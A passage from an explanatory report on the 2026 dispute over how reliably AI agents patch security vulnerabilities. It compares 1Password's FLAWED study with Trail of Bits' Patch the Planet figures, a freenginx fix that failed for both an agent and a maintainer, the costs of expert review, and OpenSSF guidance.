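In 2017 Frank Li and Vern Paxson found that about 7% of security patches in open-source projects were incomplete and about 5% were harmful. Trail of Bits has more recent figures from its consulting work, in which engineers report vulnerabilities to a client and then check the client's fixes. Of 2,265 first fixes between 2024 and 2026, 283 failed to resolve the issue fully, or 12.5% (confidence interval 10.5% to 14.5%). The true rate may be higher, because clients sometimes corrected a mistake after an informal conversation, before the formal review. The figure is unsurprisingly higher than Li and Paxson's 7%, since it covers first attempts and an expert checked each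 one.

In FLAWED, 51.5% of the patches left the vulnerability in place. That figure can't fairly be compared with the 12.5%, because Trail of Bits' clients were repairing their own software from a detailed report, and nobody had selected their bugs for difficulty. A fair comparison would give developers and agents the same six vulnerabilities, the same information and the same time, and have experts grade the results without knowing who wrote each patch.

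Ottenheimer counts two human fixes that somebody checked, for Copy Fail and for freenginx, and notes that both were faulty. These cases can't give a failure rate because they became known through their faults. Neither Ottenheimer nor Trail of Bits reports a fault in the maintainers' fixes for the other five vulnerabilities. But the freenginx case does show that a person and an agent made the same mistake.

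#### Two fixes for freenginx

freenginx can run scripts in the language Perl while it handles a web request. A script can hand it a callback to run later, and the bug was that Perl could destroy the callback before freenginx used it. There were three code paths with this flaw.

Trail of Bits submitted a patch through Patch the Planet, its joint programme with OpenAI. An agent wrote the patch under an engineer's direction. It kept the callback alive until freenginx needed it, but left one of the three paths open.

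It also introduced a new crash. When a request timed out early, freenginx shut the request down before releasing the callback. Releasing the callback could trigger more Perl code, and if that code accessed the request after it was shut down, the server process crashed.

The maintainer closed the pull request and wrote a separate fix, which covered all three paths but caused the same crash during cleanup. Trail of Bits accepts the study's criticism of its patch.

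Rerunning the original attack would not have exposed the crash, because it happens only when a request ends early. Searching for other instances of the original flaw would not have found it either, because the repair itself introduced the faulty behaviour. Finding it required checking what happens to an object that now lives longer than it did before the repair.

#### What happened to the other patches

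Patch the Planet produced 64 pull requests in its first week, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). By 14 September, maintainers had decided on 186 pull requests and merged 126 of them (67.7%). In 91 of the merged pull requests, they accepted the security fix as first proposed. Most of the 60 they closed had been superseded by other work or did not fit a project's policy or scope. Maintainers raised explicit technical objections to only four.

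These results are much better than FLAWED's, but they reflect the combined work of agents and experts, because engineers directed the agents and checked their work before any maintainer saw it. A merge also does not prove that a patch is correct, just as a rejection in METR's study of ordinary patches did not always mean that the code was wrong.

Trail of Bits also searched about 33,500 later commits in the same projects for repairs to its own patches. It found at least ten functional bugs, four problems with builds, tests or releases, and one slowdown, but no exploitable vulnerability. In go-jose, a library for encrypted messages, a patch stopped a crash caused by a missing header. But the patch also exposed an old gap in the checks, so the library would accept a message whose key was the wrong length for its declared algorithm. Searches like this find only faults that someone has since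 repaired.

### Which figures conflict

Most of the numbers in this dispute count different things:

| Figure | What it covers | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| 26.0% (1Password) | all 6,080 patches | fixed, with no other effects |
| 31% (1Password) | patches written with correct guidance | fixed, with no other effects |
| 15% (1Password) | patches written with wrong guidance | fixed, with no other effects |
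| 65.0% and 15.2% (Ottenheimer) | patches with correct and with wrong guidance | a "fix rate" |
| 86% (Trail of Bits) | patches by agents that could run code and had no orders to apply a wrong fix | the supplied exploit fails |
| 67.7% (Trail of Bits) | 186 pull requests from agents and engineers | the maintainers merged it |
| 87.5% (Trail of Bits) | 2,265 first fixes by developers | the reported issue is gone |

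Only the 31% and 65.0% figures appear to contradict each other, since both are for patches written with correct guidance. Ottenheimer took the 65.0% figure from the August paper, and it probably includes patches that fixed the vulnerability but changed other behaviour. If so, the near match between 15% and 15.2% is a coincidence. Either way, wrong guidance substantially lowered the success rate.

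### Scholarship and interests

Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, objects instead that the paper looks like academic research without meeting its standards. The 1Password paper cites only 19 sources, mostly company blog posts, and says there is very little prior work. Hussain names AutoPatchBench as an obvious omission. Meta's announcement of that benchmark (2025) had already listed earlier studies by Google, including one that reported a 15% fix rate for crashes found by fuzzing.

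Hussain also found arithmetic slips and a diagram missing the asterisks described in its caption. The paper uses "peer review" for comments from three people in the industry, and it credits only Trail of Bits' engineers with work on Patch the Planet that two other companies shared. Hussain asked for a correction or a retraction. These faults are reasons to be more suspicious of the paper, but none shows that a particular result is wrong, and Hussain doesn't offer a better estimate.

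Both companies have a stake in the dispute. 1Password sells security and used the study to launch its research team, Off-by-1 Labs. Trail of Bits works with OpenAI, whose model and patching programme the study criticised. According to Hussain, everyone who wrote the paper had come to 1Password from Trail of Bits, where Hussain had also worked. Ottenheimer accuses 1Password's researchers of publishing a headline they knew to be false. The evidence is mixed. They left the grading errors out of the abstract and the blog post, but they described them in the paper and released every patch, which allowed Trail of Bits to do its own analysis.

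#### The October revision

1Password changed the presentation of the study much more than its results. The totals of 26.0% and 53.9% are the same as in August. The paper's title now refers to patches for "complex, novel vulnerabilities" instead of patches by "frontier models" in general, which addresses the complaint that readers would apply the 26% to all bugs. The blog post now opens with the effect of good and bad information. In it, 1Password also concedes that the constraints the team chose may have limited what the agents could produce.

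The two versions also state different hypotheses. In August, Mierczuk and colleagues wrote that they had expected the models to leave a flaw unfixed or add a new one more than 30% of the time. The revised October post says the team expected a success rate above 67%. The same data confirm the August prediction and refute the October one, so neither version should get extra credit for predicting the outcome. A note on the revised post says that Hoodlet, who co-wrote the original, did not write the updates.

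### What expert review costs

An attempt in FLAWED cost $2.11 on average with ChatGPT 5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including the automatic validation. If 26% of patches are clean, it takes about four attempts to get one, or $8 to $11, and identifying the clean patch among them is the more expensive step.

Let p be the share of patches that are clean, and suppose that reviewing a patch takes a fraction f of the time an expert would need to write the fix. The reviewer reads 1/p patches on average before reaching a clean one, so the agent saves time only if

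f / p < 1, or f < p.

When 26% of patches are clean, reviewing them saves time only if each review takes less than about a quarter of the time needed to write the fix. For the easiest of the six vulnerabilities, where 60% of the patches were clean, a reviewer would read fewer than two on average to find a clean one. For the hardest, where 3% were clean, the average would be 33.

FLAWED argues that f is often 1 or more, because judging a security patch properly takes at least as much understanding as writing one. If that were always true, neither a perfect agent nor a colleague whose work needed review would save any time. In practice, f falls after the first patch because the reviewer already understands the bug. Automatic checks can also discard many bad patches before anyone reads them. The argument is strongest for flaws like the one in freenginx, where the hard part is seeing what could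 go wrong.

Research has the same problem. Team Atlanta read the 630 patches in its 2026 experiment and checked 456 of them a second time. FLAWED graded 6,080 patches, almost ten times Team Atlanta's total. At 15 minutes each, reading them all once would take one person about 1,520 hours, which explains why FLAWED used models as graders despite their errors.

### The OpenSSF guide

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, covers the dispute in its 2026 guide for developers. In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler reports the 26% figure but says it applies only to complex vulnerabilities, and calls the 86% figure far too generous as a measure of full repair. For a broader range of bugs, Wheeler cites PatchBench, where agents solved roughly half the tasks.

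The guide advises developers not to assume that AI can correctly fix every vulnerability. It encourages them to use AI for repairs confined to one line or a few neighbouring lines, since models are especially good at these once told what to fix. Models are weakest on complex flaws and on code that depends on local context. In those cases, developers should expect some patches to handle only a special case, and should check whether a patch introduces new vulnerabilities or breaks existing features. Wheeler limits this assessment to 2026 models, but adds that the weakness is unlikely to disappear suddenly and that not everyone can use the best systems.
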